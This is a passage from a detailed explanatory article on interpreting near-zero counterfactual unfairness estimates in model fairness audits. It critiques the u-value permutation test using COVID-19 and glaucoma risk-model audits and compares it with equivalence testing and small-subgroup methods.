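# Interpreting near-zero estimates of counterfactual unfairness when protected attributes are weakly associated with outcomes

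## What counterfactual unfairness estimates measure, and what identification means

A fairness audit checks whether a predictive model works differently for different groups of people, for instance by race or gender. The simplest audits compare the groups as they appear in the data. Others estimate what would have happened if a person had belonged to another group or gone without a treatment. The result is a counterfactual unfairness estimate, and a value of zero means that the model meets some counterfactual standard of fairness.

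The two sorts of audit can disagree sharply. In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) examined a model that predicts glaucoma surgery. The share of actual surgery patients that the model identified differed by 33 percentage points between race-and-gender groups, but their estimates of counterfactual unfairness were near zero. They urged caution about these estimates because race and gender were only weakly associated with surgery in their data. Whether that is the right reason for caution depends on what the estimates measure and what anyone could have learned from the data.

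### Gaps between groups

Suppose a hospital model flags patients who are likely to have a complication, and an auditor checks whether it treats patients unfairly based on a protected attribute, A. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient has the complication, and the prediction Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient. Here are invented counts for 200 patients.

| | Group A = 0 | Group A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
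| Complication, flagged | 32 | 12 |
| Complication, not flagged | 8 | 8 |
| No complication, flagged | 12 | 8 |
| No complication, not flagged | 48 | 72 |
| All patients | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The model flags 44 of 100 patients in group 0 and 20 of 100 in the other group, a gap of 0.24. Some of that gap is presumably due to complications being twice as common in group 0. Equalized odds allows for this by comparing patients with the same outcome. It requires the two groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Here the true positive rates are 0.80 (32 of 40) in group 0 and 0.60 (12 of 20) in the other group, and the false positive rates are 0.20 (12 of 60) and 0.10 (8 of 80). The glaucoma gap of 33 points is a gap in true positive rates.

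All of these are observational disparities, which can be computed from the four rows of counts alone and do not measure causal effects.

### Changing the person's group

An auditor needs a model of how the variables' values are determined to say what a prediction would have been if the person had belonged to another group. A structural causal model has one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and unobserved background factors. The model also includes a probability distribution over the background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

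In 2017 Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, illustrated this with a car insurer. The example has three observed variables and one hidden cause:

A (race) → X (preference for red cars) ← U (aggressive driving) → Y (accidents)

Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

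Let race A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the background factor U be independent of A with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X = A + U and accidents Y = U. An insurer who predicts accidents from X alone by linear regression gets Ŷ = 0.8(X − 0.5). For a driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5, the prediction is 0.8. To calculate the counterfactual prediction, we infer that U = 0.5, set A to 0, and recompute everything downstream. X falls to 0.5 and the prediction falls to 0. Changing race shifts every driver's prediction by 0.8, even though race and accidents have no association. If the insurer also includes race in the regression, the fitted prediction becomes X − A, which equals U and so does not depend on race.

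A weak association between the protected attribute and the outcome does not generally bring counterfactual unfairness closer to zero. If a particular statistic does shrink towards zero when the association is weak, that is a property of the statistic, not of counterfactual unfairness.

Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive with the attribute set to a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

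P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides concern the same people, those who actually have A = a, and differ only in the value of the attribute and whatever follows from it. This was intended as a condition on individuals. The weaker requirement that the two averages match across the population was rejected because a model could meet it while discriminating strongly against half the people and strongly in favour of the other half.

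Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are practically equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that for any predictor with equal flagging rates, one can construct a causal world that fits the data and in which the predictor is counterfactually unfair, which seems to rule out equivalence. Counterfactual fairness does imply demographic parity if A shares no hidden cause with the other variables, as *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves for a model of university admissions. Under that condition, people in group a, had they been in group a′, would have received the same distribution of predictions as the people actually in a′. Counterfactual fairness makes that distribution equal to the one group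 a actually received, so the two groups have equal flagging rates.

This result implies that if a gap like the 0.24 in the table is not due to sampling error, and nothing confounds the protected attribute, the model cannot be counterfactually fair in this sense. A large gap can occur alongside a true zero only if there is a hidden common cause or the zero measures a different criterion.

### Changing the treatment

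A near-zero estimate often measures another criterion, because auditors also use "counterfactual" in a second sense. When doctors act on a risk prediction, a patient flagged by the model may receive treatment and avoid the complication. The records then show a false alarm even though the model was right. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, therefore proposed judging such models against Y⁰, the outcome each person would have had without treatment, with their group unchanged.

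Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) extended the approach to combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*. The counterfactual false positive rate for group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a), and the counterfactual false negative rate is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a). A model satisfies counterfactual equalized odds when both rates are the same in every group.

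The correction can widen or narrow a disparity. Suppose that the eight patients in group 1 of the table who were flagged and had no complication avoided one only because doctors treated them, and that treatment changed no one else's outcome. Those eight now count as correct predictions. The false positive rate in group 1 drops from 0.10 to 0, and its false negative rate drops from 0.40 to 8 of 28, or about 0.29. Both rates stay at 0.20 in group 0. The gap in false negative rates shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.09, and the gap in false positive rates grows from 0.10 to 0.20.

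Researchers who work with treatment counterfactuals have reasons for not intervening on a person's group. Wastvedt and colleagues say the causal assumptions are hard to establish for socially constructed characteristics like race and gender. Coston and colleagues add that the assumptions either require a complete structural model or rule out important predictors such as a person's prior history. Kusner and colleagues, however, regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, some of which researchers can carry out, such as randomizing the names on job applications. The dispute is unresolved, so readers of an audit have to check which counterfactual it uses. For their glaucoma audit, Souligne and Subbian used the methods of Wastvedt and colleagues but made group membership the hypothetical intervention.

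### Confounding, ignorability and identification

Nobody can observe both a treated patient's outcome and the outcome the same patient would have had without treatment. Likewise, nobody can observe the outcome a person would have had if their race were different. Identification means that assumptions make it possible to determine such a counterfactual quantity from the distribution of observed data. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) define a quantity as identified if any two causal models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same distribution of observed data also agree on that quantity. This definition does not depend on sample size because it assumes the auditor knows the distribution exactly.

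The usual obstacle is confounding, a cause shared by two variables that creates or hides an association between them. In an example from *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022), gender influences both the severity of a disease and the patient's survival, so an analyst who leaves gender out will misjudge the effect of severity. Kusner and colleagues expect protected attributes to be unconfounded, since little comes before a person's race or sex. Plečko and Bareinboim think this is too strong, and point to China's one-child policy, which shifted the sex ratio mainly in urban areas and so left sex associated with location even though neither causes the other.

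Ignorability is the assumption that the recorded features take care of confounding. In symbols, Y⁰ is independent of the treatment T given the features X. Two companions usually go with it. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of an untreated person is that person's Y⁰, and positivity means that every kind of person has some chance of going untreated. Together the three give

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

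The left side is counterfactual, but it is identified because the right side is an average over untreated people in the records. Coston and colleagues applied this to child-welfare hotlines, where the "treatment" is an investigation of the family. Ignorability would fail there if call screeners responded to fear in a caller's voice, the fear predicted later harm, and nobody recorded it. Coston and colleagues note that the assumption is untestable, but they find it reasonable here because the records contain most of the information screeners use.

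Without an assumption that strong, the data may still narrow the answer to a range, which is called partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it with missing outcomes. Suppose 80% of patients have a recorded outcome, 30% of those had a complication, and nothing is known about the other 20% of patients. The overall complication rate then lies between 24% (no complications among the missing) and 44% (complications in all of them). Adding a million patients with the same share of missing records would not narrow the range. Assuming that the missing patients resemble the others would reduce it to a single value, but stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

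Weak identification is a different problem, in which the assumptions fix a single value but come close to failing. In *Extrapolating LATE with Weak IVs* (2025), the quantity remains point identified as long as the identifying assumption holds, even barely, and becomes partially identified once the assumption fails.

The standard example involves an instrument, a variable that shifts the cause of interest and affects the outcome only through that cause. If the instrument barely shifts the cause, the usual confidence intervals can look informative and still miss the true value. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, recomputed estimates of how strongly consumption growth responds to interest rates, using earlier financial data as instruments. For the United States, the conventional interval ran from −0.09 to 0.20, which looks like a fairly precise estimate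 near zero. One method that remains valid with weak instruments returned the entire number line, while others gave narrower intervals, such as −0.27 to 0.12. In this example, the link from instrument to cause is weak, but the link from cause to outcome, which is the one at issue in the glaucoma audit, may be of any size.

### What "limited identifiability" can mean

Souligne and Subbian write that low unfairness values reflect "limited identifiability of group-based dependence within the data" when protected attributes are only weakly associated with the outcome. Even specialists use the vocabulary of identification loosely, and Lewbel's *The Identification Zoo* (2019) counts over two dozen terms for it in econometrics. In an audit, "limited identifiability" can refer to four situations that call for quite different responses.

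In a hypothetical study, researchers send an employer 100,000 job applications with randomly assigned names, half suggesting one race and half another. About 20% of each half lead to an interview, and the estimated difference is zero, with a 95% margin of error of roughly half a percentage point. This shows that the average effect of the name is small or absent.

With 200 applications and the same estimate of zero, the margin of error is about 11 points. The effect is still identified because the random assignment is the same, but ruling out a serious disadvantage would require more applications.

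Sending more applications would not show whether the effect is zero for each applicant, because each application went out under only one name. An average effect of zero is consistent with both an employer who ignores names and one who favours some applicants and penalizes others to the same extent. A later section proves that this limit also applies to prediction models.

If the researchers instead used the employer's old files, without randomization, and adjusted for recorded qualifications, they could again get a single estimate with a narrow margin of error. But that estimate is the effect of race only if the files contain every common cause that matters, which the researchers cannot confirm from the files alone. An unrecorded common cause could offset a real disadvantage and produce the same estimate of zero. More records would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still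 depend on the assumption that no important common cause is missing.

Weak association does not by itself make an effect unidentified. In the large experiment, the association between name and interview is about as weak as it can be, but the effect is still identified because random assignment rules out confounding. A precise zero under sound assumptions is informative because it excludes every average effect larger than the margin of error. Weak association does, however, raise the sample size needed to tell a small effect from none. If there is reason to doubt the glaucoma zeros, it must therefore be too few patients, a hidden cause, or a statistic that tends to zero whatever the model does.

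## The COVID-19 risk model and the permutation test for unfairness

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a large health system in the American Midwest used a risk model to help decide which patients to transfer to its dedicated COVID-19 hospitals. The model predicted severe disease, defined as intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. Wastvedt and colleagues audited it with methods that Souligne and Subbian later adapted for their glaucoma audit. If the near-zero estimates in the glaucoma audit come from a statistic that tends toward zero regardless of the model's predictions, the same flaw should be visible in the COVID-19 audit, whose definitions are published in full.

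The audit covered 3,519 adults who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. The outcome Y was readmission or death within 30 days, and the treatment T was a transfer. Patients with a risk score above 0.15, about a fifth of the total, counted as flagged. The audit divided patients into six groups by combining two age bands (under 55, and 55 or over) with three racial categories (white, Black, and all others).

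### Estimating error rates without treatment

The criterion was counterfactual equalized odds, where Y⁰ is the outcome without a transfer. Nobody knows Y⁰ for the transferred patients, so the estimates have to come from patients who were not transferred.

The patients who were not transferred are a skewed sample, because the model's scores influenced who was transferred. Suppose 100 patients in one group would be readmitted or die without a transfer, and the model flags 60 of them. The counterfactual false negative rate is then 0.40. If doctors transfer half of the flagged patients and a tenth of the others, 30 flagged and 36 unflagged patients remain. The false negative rate among them is 36 of 66, or 0.55.

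Inverse probability weighting corrects this by letting each remaining patient stand in for similar patients who left. Let π be a patient's propensity score, the probability of a transfer given the patient's group, recorded features and flag. A patient who stayed gets the weight w = 1/(1 − π), and a transferred patient gets 0. In the example, the 30 flagged patients have a weight of 2 and count as 60, while the 36 unflagged patients have a weight of 1/0.9 and count as 40. The estimate is 0.40 again. In general, with sums over the patients in group a,

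cFNR(a) = Σ w(1 − Ŷ)Y / Σ wY

cFPR(a) = Σ wŶ(1 − Y) / Σ w(1 − Y),

where cFNR and cFPR are the counterfactual false negative and false positive rates. Weighting works because a patient who has a probability 1 − π of staying gets a weight of 1 on average. It relies on ignorability, and it needs a good model of π. For the hospital study, Wastvedt and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on illnesses, medications, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs, and dropped 19 patients whose probability of transfer was above 0.7. When they deliberately used a wrong propensity model in a simulation, the estimates for individual groups were biased. The biases happened to cancel in the summary across groups, but the paper warns that this will not happen in general.

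They also derived doubly robust estimators, which add an outcome model to the treatment model and remain consistent if either is correct. They preferred weighting alone because clinicians usually know more about how they choose treatments than about why patients deteriorate.

The correction matters when interpreting an estimate of zero, because groups can have identical ordinary error rates but different counterfactual ones. In one simulation, Wastvedt and colleagues fixed the ordinary false positive rate at 10% and the ordinary false negative rate at 20% in every group. They then varied how often treatment prevented the event in the smallest group, where 60% of the patients who would have had the event without treatment were treated. If treatment prevents the event in 20% of those treated patients, the group's counterfactual false negative rate is about 0.28. If it prevents the event in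 60% of them, the rate is about 0.45. These two rates are the present author's calculation and assume that flags depend only on the recorded outcome. The rate rises because patients whose events are prevented are recorded as not having the event, and the model leaves 90% of patients with that record unflagged.

### Summarizing six groups in one number

Six groups form 15 pairs. Wastvedt and colleagues take the absolute difference in error rates within each pair, then summarize these differences by their average (Δ_AVG), maximum (Δ_MAX) and variance (Δ_VAR). Each summary has one version for false positives and another for false negatives.

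The average difference between pairs of groups can be small even when the model serves one group badly. Suppose one group has a false negative rate of 0.50 and every other group has a rate of 0.20. With four groups, half of the pairs differ by 0.30, so the average is 0.15. With ten groups, only 9 of the 45 pairs differ, and the average falls to 0.06. With twenty groups it is 0.03, although the worst-off group's rate is still 0.50. The maximum difference is 0.30 in all three cases. Wastvedt and colleagues proposed the maximum for this reason, and the variance to distinguish one outlying group from rates that are spread evenly.

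Auditing race and gender separately would hide more unfairness. Wastvedt and colleagues simulated four groups and gradually raised the false negative rate of the smallest, which made up 4% of the population. A summary that compared only one attribute at a time barely changed, because it merged the small group with larger ones. Their average over intersecting groups rose clearly.

### Why zero is a difficult value

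All three summaries use absolute values, so sampling error in a fair model does not average out. If two groups have the same true rate of 0.30 and 100 relevant patients each, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.065. Positive and negative errors are equally likely, but the absolute value makes them all positive, so the expected estimate is about 0.05 even though the true difference is zero. With 10,000 patients in each group, the expected estimate would be about 0.005.

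In simulations, Wastvedt and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 artificial patients and measured its true error rates on another 50,000. They then estimated its unfairness from fresh samples of 1,000, 5,000, 7,000 or 9,000, repeating each estimate 500 times. The smallest of the four groups made up 6% of the population, or about 60 people in a sample of 1,000. When the true unfairness was low, every estimation method overstated it in small samples, and the estimates approached the true value as the samples grew. The estimates were about right at every sample size when several groups had substantially different error rates.

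Having too few patients tends to increase these summaries. One pair of groups may still match by chance, but an average over many pairs is unlikely to be near zero just because there are few patients. A near-zero summary probably has another explanation, such as small true gaps, dilution across many groups, or bias in the estimates.

The bootstrap, the usual way to measure uncertainty, also fails when the true gap is zero, because zero lies on the boundary of the possible values. The bootstrap repeatedly draws n patients, with replacement, from the n patients in the data, recomputes the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the sampling error. When the true gap is zero, the estimate can never be too low. But the bootstrap centres its samples on the observed gap, which is almost never exactly zero, and so produces errors in both directions. A larger sample does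 not help, because the observed gap and its standard error shrink at the same rate. Statistics built on absolute values generally have this problem, though *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) proves that the ordinary bootstrap remains valid for its own test.

Wastvedt and colleagues used a rescaled bootstrap, which draws smaller samples of m patients. The noise in these samples is larger, so the observed gap becomes small by comparison and the bootstrap behaves more as it would around a true zero. Let θ̂ be the estimate from all n patients and θ̂*ᵢ the estimate from the i-th small sample. The rescaled deviations are

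dᵢ = √m (θ̂*ᵢ − θ̂),

and the standard error of θ̂ is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. In theory m must grow with n, but more slowly. The hospital study used m = n^0.85, or about 1,030 patients, which makes the noise only about 1.8 times as large as in a full-sized sample. A smaller m would imitate the boundary better but leave too few patients in the small groups.

Wastvedt and colleagues compared three ways of turning these standard errors into 90% confidence intervals. When unfairness was low and samples were small, only the bootstrap t-interval contained the true value close to 90% of the time. It takes its cut-off points from the resampled deviations rather than a normal curve.

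### The u-value

An auditor also needs a rule for deciding whether an estimate is acceptable. Wastvedt and colleagues proposed the unfairness value, or u-value. The auditor first chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable disparity. A computer then shuffles the group labels among the patients, leaving everything else in place, and recalculates the summary. In the shuffled data, group membership has nothing to do with the model's errors, so whatever disparity remains is noise. (Researchers who test language models use paraphrases for a similar purpose, to see how much an output varies when nothing relevant has changed.) After P shuffles,

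u(δ) = (number of shuffles in which Δ_observed − Δ_shuffled > δ) / P.

A low u-value counts in the model's favour. Wastvedt and colleagues treat a statistically significant u-value (conventionally, below 0.05) as rejecting the hypothesis that unfairness exceeds the tolerance.

In the hospital study, with δ = 0.1, the average and the maximum both had large u-values, indicating unfairness. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age group. The variance passed the test, which Wastvedt and colleagues interpreted as a lack of unfairness on that measure.

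That pass means very little, because variance is in squared units, which makes 0.1 a very large tolerance. By my calculation from the paper's definition, the variance of the 15 differences can exceed 0.1 only if two groups' error rates differ by at least 61 percentage points. The printed formula for the estimator has a smaller divisor, which would lower that figure to between 26 and 37 points, depending on whether each pair counts once or twice. On any of these readings, a model could far exceed a tolerance of 10 points and still pass.

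A conventional test takes zero unfairness as its null hypothesis, and people easily misread a failure to reject it as proof that the model is fair. Wastvedt and colleagues instead start from the null hypothesis that the model's unfairness exceeds the tolerance, which they hope will discourage the "ethics washing" of harmful algorithms. They describe the test as mathematically equivalent to a non-inferiority test, which drug trials use to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin.

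The aim is sound, but the formula does not achieve it. Δ_shuffled can never be negative, so if the observed value is at or below δ, no shuffle can satisfy the inequality, and u is exactly 0 whether there are 50 patients or 50,000. An observed gap of 0.08 from a tiny sample therefore gets the best possible score, although the true gap could easily be 0.20.

Above the tolerance, noise lowers the u-value. For a single pair of groups with normally distributed error and standard error s,

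u(δ) = P(|Z| < (Δ_observed − δ)/s),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The table compares this with the p-value of an actual non-inferiority test, which is the probability of an estimate at least this low if the true gap were exactly 0.10. All of its figures are the present author's calculation.

| Standard error | u-value, gap 0.08 | p-value, gap 0.08 | u-value, gap 0.12 | p-value, gap 0.12 |
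|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.58 |

With an observed gap of 0.08, the model passes the non-inferiority test only when the estimate is precise, but it passes the u-value test every time. With an observed gap of 0.12, the model passes neither test, but the u-value falls from 0.95 to 0.16 as the data get worse, so a reader who takes a lower u-value to mean less unfairness would wrongly conclude that the model had become fairer.

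The reference distribution is wrong. Comparing the observed gap with δ plus the shuffled gaps assumes that a model with a true gap of δ would always produce estimates above δ, but its estimates would fall on both sides. By the same calculation, a model whose true gap is exactly 0.10 would pass about half the time at each of the three standard errors, whereas it would pass a valid 5% test at most 5% of the time. For a single pair, the u-value is therefore little more than a check of whether the estimate is below the tolerance.

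The test is even more lenient for summaries over many groups, because their shuffled values are seldom close to zero. If the error rates of six groups each have a standard error of 0.10, an observed average can reach a little over 0.15 and still pass at a tolerance of 0.10. Smaller samples would raise that limit.

These calculations use the formula in the July 2023 manuscript. The version published that year in *Biostatistics* still describes the u-value as a measure of the relative extremity of unfairness. The paper's bootstrap t-interval is a better safeguard. An auditor can require its upper end to lie below δ, and a small sample makes that requirement harder to meet because it widens the interval.

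The raw summary and the u-value need separate interpretations in other audits too, including the glaucoma one. A small sample of patients tends to inflate the summary but can lower the u-value, and a u-value of 0 may mean only that the summary was below the tolerance.

### Showing that a gap is small

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators use equivalence testing, an existing statistical method that puts the burden of proof on the model, to check whether a firm complies with a fairness rule. The paper objects to tests of zero disparity because they flag trivial gaps when there is enough data and miss serious ones when there is too little. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule that out.

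The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against a gap of +δ or more and one against a gap of −δ or less. Running both at the 5% level is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) similarly compares intervals with a tolerance band to evaluate a system for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to approve care. It uses a conventional significance test only as a first screen, because real disparities in small subgroups may not reach significance.

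Equivalence tests need a lot of data. Suppose that two groups have the same true error rate of 30%, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 0.05. By the present author's calculation, with the standard normal approximation, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,440.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level, and the 1.282 from the 20% chance of failure, half of which falls on each side. With 1,440 people per group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.017, the 90% interval extends 0.028 on either side of the estimate, and the model passes if the estimate is within 0.022 of zero. With fewer than about 455 people per group, the model could not pass, because even an estimate of exactly zero would have an interval wider than the tolerance. The u-value at the same tolerance would be 0.

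Halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample size, and a small true gap also increases it. If the true gap is 0.02 instead of zero, the auditor needs about 2,900 people in each group to show that the gap is below 0.05.

These totals count only the people who enter the error rate. For a counterfactual false negative rate, they are the patients who had the event and received no treatment. If one patient in five is in this category, each group needs 7,200 patients to include 1,440 of them, and unequal weights would raise that number. The hospital audit had 3,519 patients, roughly 490 of them Black. It used a tolerance of 0.1, for which the same formula gives 360 relevant people per group. Even at that tolerance, the audit was too small to show that the model's false negative rates were similar for older and younger Black patients.

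A conventional test needs almost as many people, about 1,370 per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 30% and 35%. If the auditor has only 100 per group, the model will probably pass the conventional test because no significant difference is found, but it will fail the equivalence test, which cannot be satisfied with so few people.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use this kind of calculation to measure bias. The more samples it would take to detect a gap in error rates, the less biased the model is. They apply the measure to published results for face recognition. One algorithm recognized 81.56% of Asian women and 94.44% of Asian men, a gap that a sample size of 101 would detect. It recognized 96.00% of Indian women and 96.11% of Indian men, and detecting that gap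 would take a sample size of 536,364. The measure treats the error rates as known, so it describes the size of a gap and not how much evidence an auditor has. Still, the second example shows that a non-significant result from a few thousand people is weak evidence about gaps of a tenth of a point.

A fairness test that includes a tolerance can still place the burden of proof on showing unfairness. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the disparity lies inside a tolerance interval, so a significant result establishes a violation, while a non-significant one leaves the question open. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates two uses for tests of this kind. Certifying a violation requires strong protection against flagging an acceptable model, while screening allows more false alarms in order to catch disparities just beyond the tolerance.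 Both are reasonable ways to look for unfairness, but passing either kind of test does not establish that a model's disparity is within the tolerance.

### Small intersecting groups

Combining protected attributes quickly makes the groups small. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three binary attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. An audit with 1,440 people in each group would need more than 3.7 million people.

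Some groups are too small for a conventional test to detect any disadvantage. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how extreme a group's results must be for a test at the 5% level to reject equal rates of favourable predictions. If half of the population receives an unfavourable prediction, a group of 10 needs at least 9 unfavourable predictions. If 90% of the population does, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions. They call the range below that minimum size a "no-power" zone, where no disadvantage to the group could be significant. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes the smallest disparity that a test can detect at a given group size as the resolution limit of fairness.

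Ferrara and colleagues also ran their test on real data, switching to a Bayesian method for small groups. One data set came from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and another recorded the incomes of American adults. They trained models on 20 random splits of each and compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 0.1. For one small group of defendants, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, whereas their test never did. For a large group in the income data, the test found a significant disparity that the fixed rule missed. The test is good at preventing false alarms, but because its null hypothesis is zero disparity, it can only return "no violation" for a group in the no-power zone.

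Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model is accurate enough for every group, rather than equally accurate for all. They describe the choice of null hypothesis as one between an optimist, who calls the model fair unless the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes it is not accurate enough. If a model is right for 15 of 25 people in a group, its estimated accuracy is 0.60, with a 90% interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. If the required accuracy is 0.70, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. With 1,000 people and the same estimated accuracy, both would fail it.

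The optimist's rule seems to reward an organization for not collecting data on the groups its model serves badly. Himmelreich and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, then test it by training models on growing shares of standard fairness data sets. The optimist's score generally rose with more data, because the models usually improved enough to outweigh the loss of the benefit of the doubt. This is somewhat reassuring when developers retrain their models, but not when auditors assess a finished model, because extra data can then only make the estimate more precise.

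Merging small groups can improve precision, but it can also create a near-zero gap. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, returned to the COVID-19 model and concluded that their earlier category for all other races, which combined Asian and American Indian patients, among others, was of little use. If the model misses too many patients in one of these groups and unusually few in another, the combined miss rate can look normal.

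To separate the groups, they rewrote each group's error rate as the overall rate multiplied by a ratio:

cFNR(a) = cFNR × P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1, Ŷ = 0) / P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1).

The overall rate uses data from every group, and regression models fitted to all the patients help to estimate the ratio. This approach requires the additional assumption that Y⁰ is independent of a patient's group given the recorded features. The method can also use patients without risk scores to estimate how features relate to group membership. There were 8,449 such patients, but the weighting procedure gave them a weight of only 0.004, so they were of almost no use.

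The new audit covered 3,649 patients in five racial and ethnic groups. The new method's estimate for Black patients was much less uncertain than the old method's, even though only 11 of them were in the false-negative cell that the old method relied on. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the total (about 55 people), the old method gave a false negative rate of 1 and no confidence interval. The new method gave a more plausible estimate, with an interval from 0 to 1.

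## The glaucoma surgery model whose unfairness estimates approached zero

Souligne and Subbian's glaucoma audit of April 2026 adopted the u-value but applied it to a different quantity. Their toolkit, FairLogue, has three components. The first computes observational disparities. The second is a Python translation of Wastvedt and colleagues' software, for models that guide a treatment. The third makes group membership the hypothetical intervention, so it doesn't require a treatment. They ran the first and third components on the same model, and the results suggest opposite conclusions.

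### The model and its errors

Glaucoma is the leading cause of irreversible blindness worldwide. The audited model follows one that Baxter, Saseendrakumar and colleagues (2021) described in *Predictive Analytics for Glaucoma Using Data From the All of Us Research Program*. All of Us is a US government programme that collects health records, surveys and physical measurements, and it deliberately recruits people whom medical research has neglected. They predicted whether a patient would have a laser or surgical procedure within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis, using 56 predictors such as blood pressure, body measurements, medications and other illnesses. None of the predictors measured the eye, because All of Us held structured eye-pressure readings for fewer than 20 participants. Baxter and colleagues called surgery a "crude proxy" for disease progression, since a surgeon's preferences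 also affect who has an operation.

Souligne and Subbian rebuilt the logistic regression version on a newer release of the data. Their cohort had 3,880 patients, of whom 726 (18.7%) had a procedure within six months. They held out a fifth of the data for testing and compared four groups. The model's accuracy was 0.651 and its AUROC was 0.709, so it ranked a randomly chosen surgery patient above a randomly chosen other patient about 71% of the time.

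| Group | Patients in test set | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 238 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| White men | 247 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Black women | 170 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Black men | 130 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The gap of 0.33 in true positive rates is between White women and White men, and the gap of 0.15 in false positive rates is between Black men and White women. The share of patients flagged differed by 0.20 between the most and least flagged groups. Gaps by race or gender alone were smaller. For example, true positive rates differed by 0.08 between Black and White patients and by 0.17 between women and men. The model missed more than half of the White men who had surgery but found most of the Black men who did, so the true positive rate for all men was 0.56, higher than the rate for White men.

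These rates do not quite fit the cohort. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, the model would have flagged about 34% of White men and 48% of Black men, a gap of 0.14. If half of each group had surgery, the gap would be 0.19, close to the published 0.20. The test set also included 835 people, although a fifth of 3,880 is only 776. Souligne and Subbian say they upsampled the surgery patients, which means they repeated or added records to make the rarer outcome more common. Some of these extra records may have ended up in the test set. If so, it contains less independent information than its size suggests.

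The article's results do not include surgery rates by group, but the published error rates allow a partial check of whether the association between group and surgery was weak. The true positive rate for all White patients was 0.61, roughly halfway between the rates for White women and White men. Women must therefore have made up about half of the White surgery patients, which matches their share of all White patients. Surgery was thus about equally common among White women and White men, the two groups with the largest gap in true positive rates, so the weak association did not shrink that gap.

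### The near-zero u-values and the authors' caution

For the third component, Souligne and Subbian kept the fitted model and the data, set the tolerance at 0.1, and shuffled the group labels 200 times. They used the component's "single-robust" estimator, which relies on a model of the outcome. The u-values for the average, maximum and variance of the gaps all approached zero.

They concluded that the observed disparities were statistically indistinguishable from those produced by shuffling, and that every group was equally likely to receive a correct prediction given the covariates. The first conclusion is stronger than a u-value can support. At this tolerance, an estimated gap of 0.09 would also get a u-value of zero, even if every shuffled gap were about 0.01 and chance would be very unlikely to produce a gap as large as 0.09.

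Their discussion is more careful. They write that when protected attributes are only weakly associated with the outcome, the method may lack the signal to detect systematic bias, and u-values may "converge towards zero regardless of model structure", so low values are not definitive evidence of fairness. They add that observed disparities may come from complicated relationships between demographic groups and other variables, and they recommend reading the u-values alongside the ordinary error rates.

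They also suggest comparing the component's single-robust estimator with its doubly robust one, which combines the outcome model with a model of group membership. Agreement between the two suggests a stable result, while a large discrepancy may mean that group and outcome are nearly independent. Readers cannot make this comparison for the glaucoma model because the published results use only the single-robust estimator.

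### Noise and the tolerance

Small groups and a generous tolerance are the simplest possible explanations for a u-value of zero despite a 33-point gap. The table below tests them by using the published error rates to apply the u-value formula directly to the observational gaps. It uses a tolerance of 0.1 and a surgery rate of 18.7% in every group. The u-values are approximate because the calculation treats sampling errors as normally distributed.

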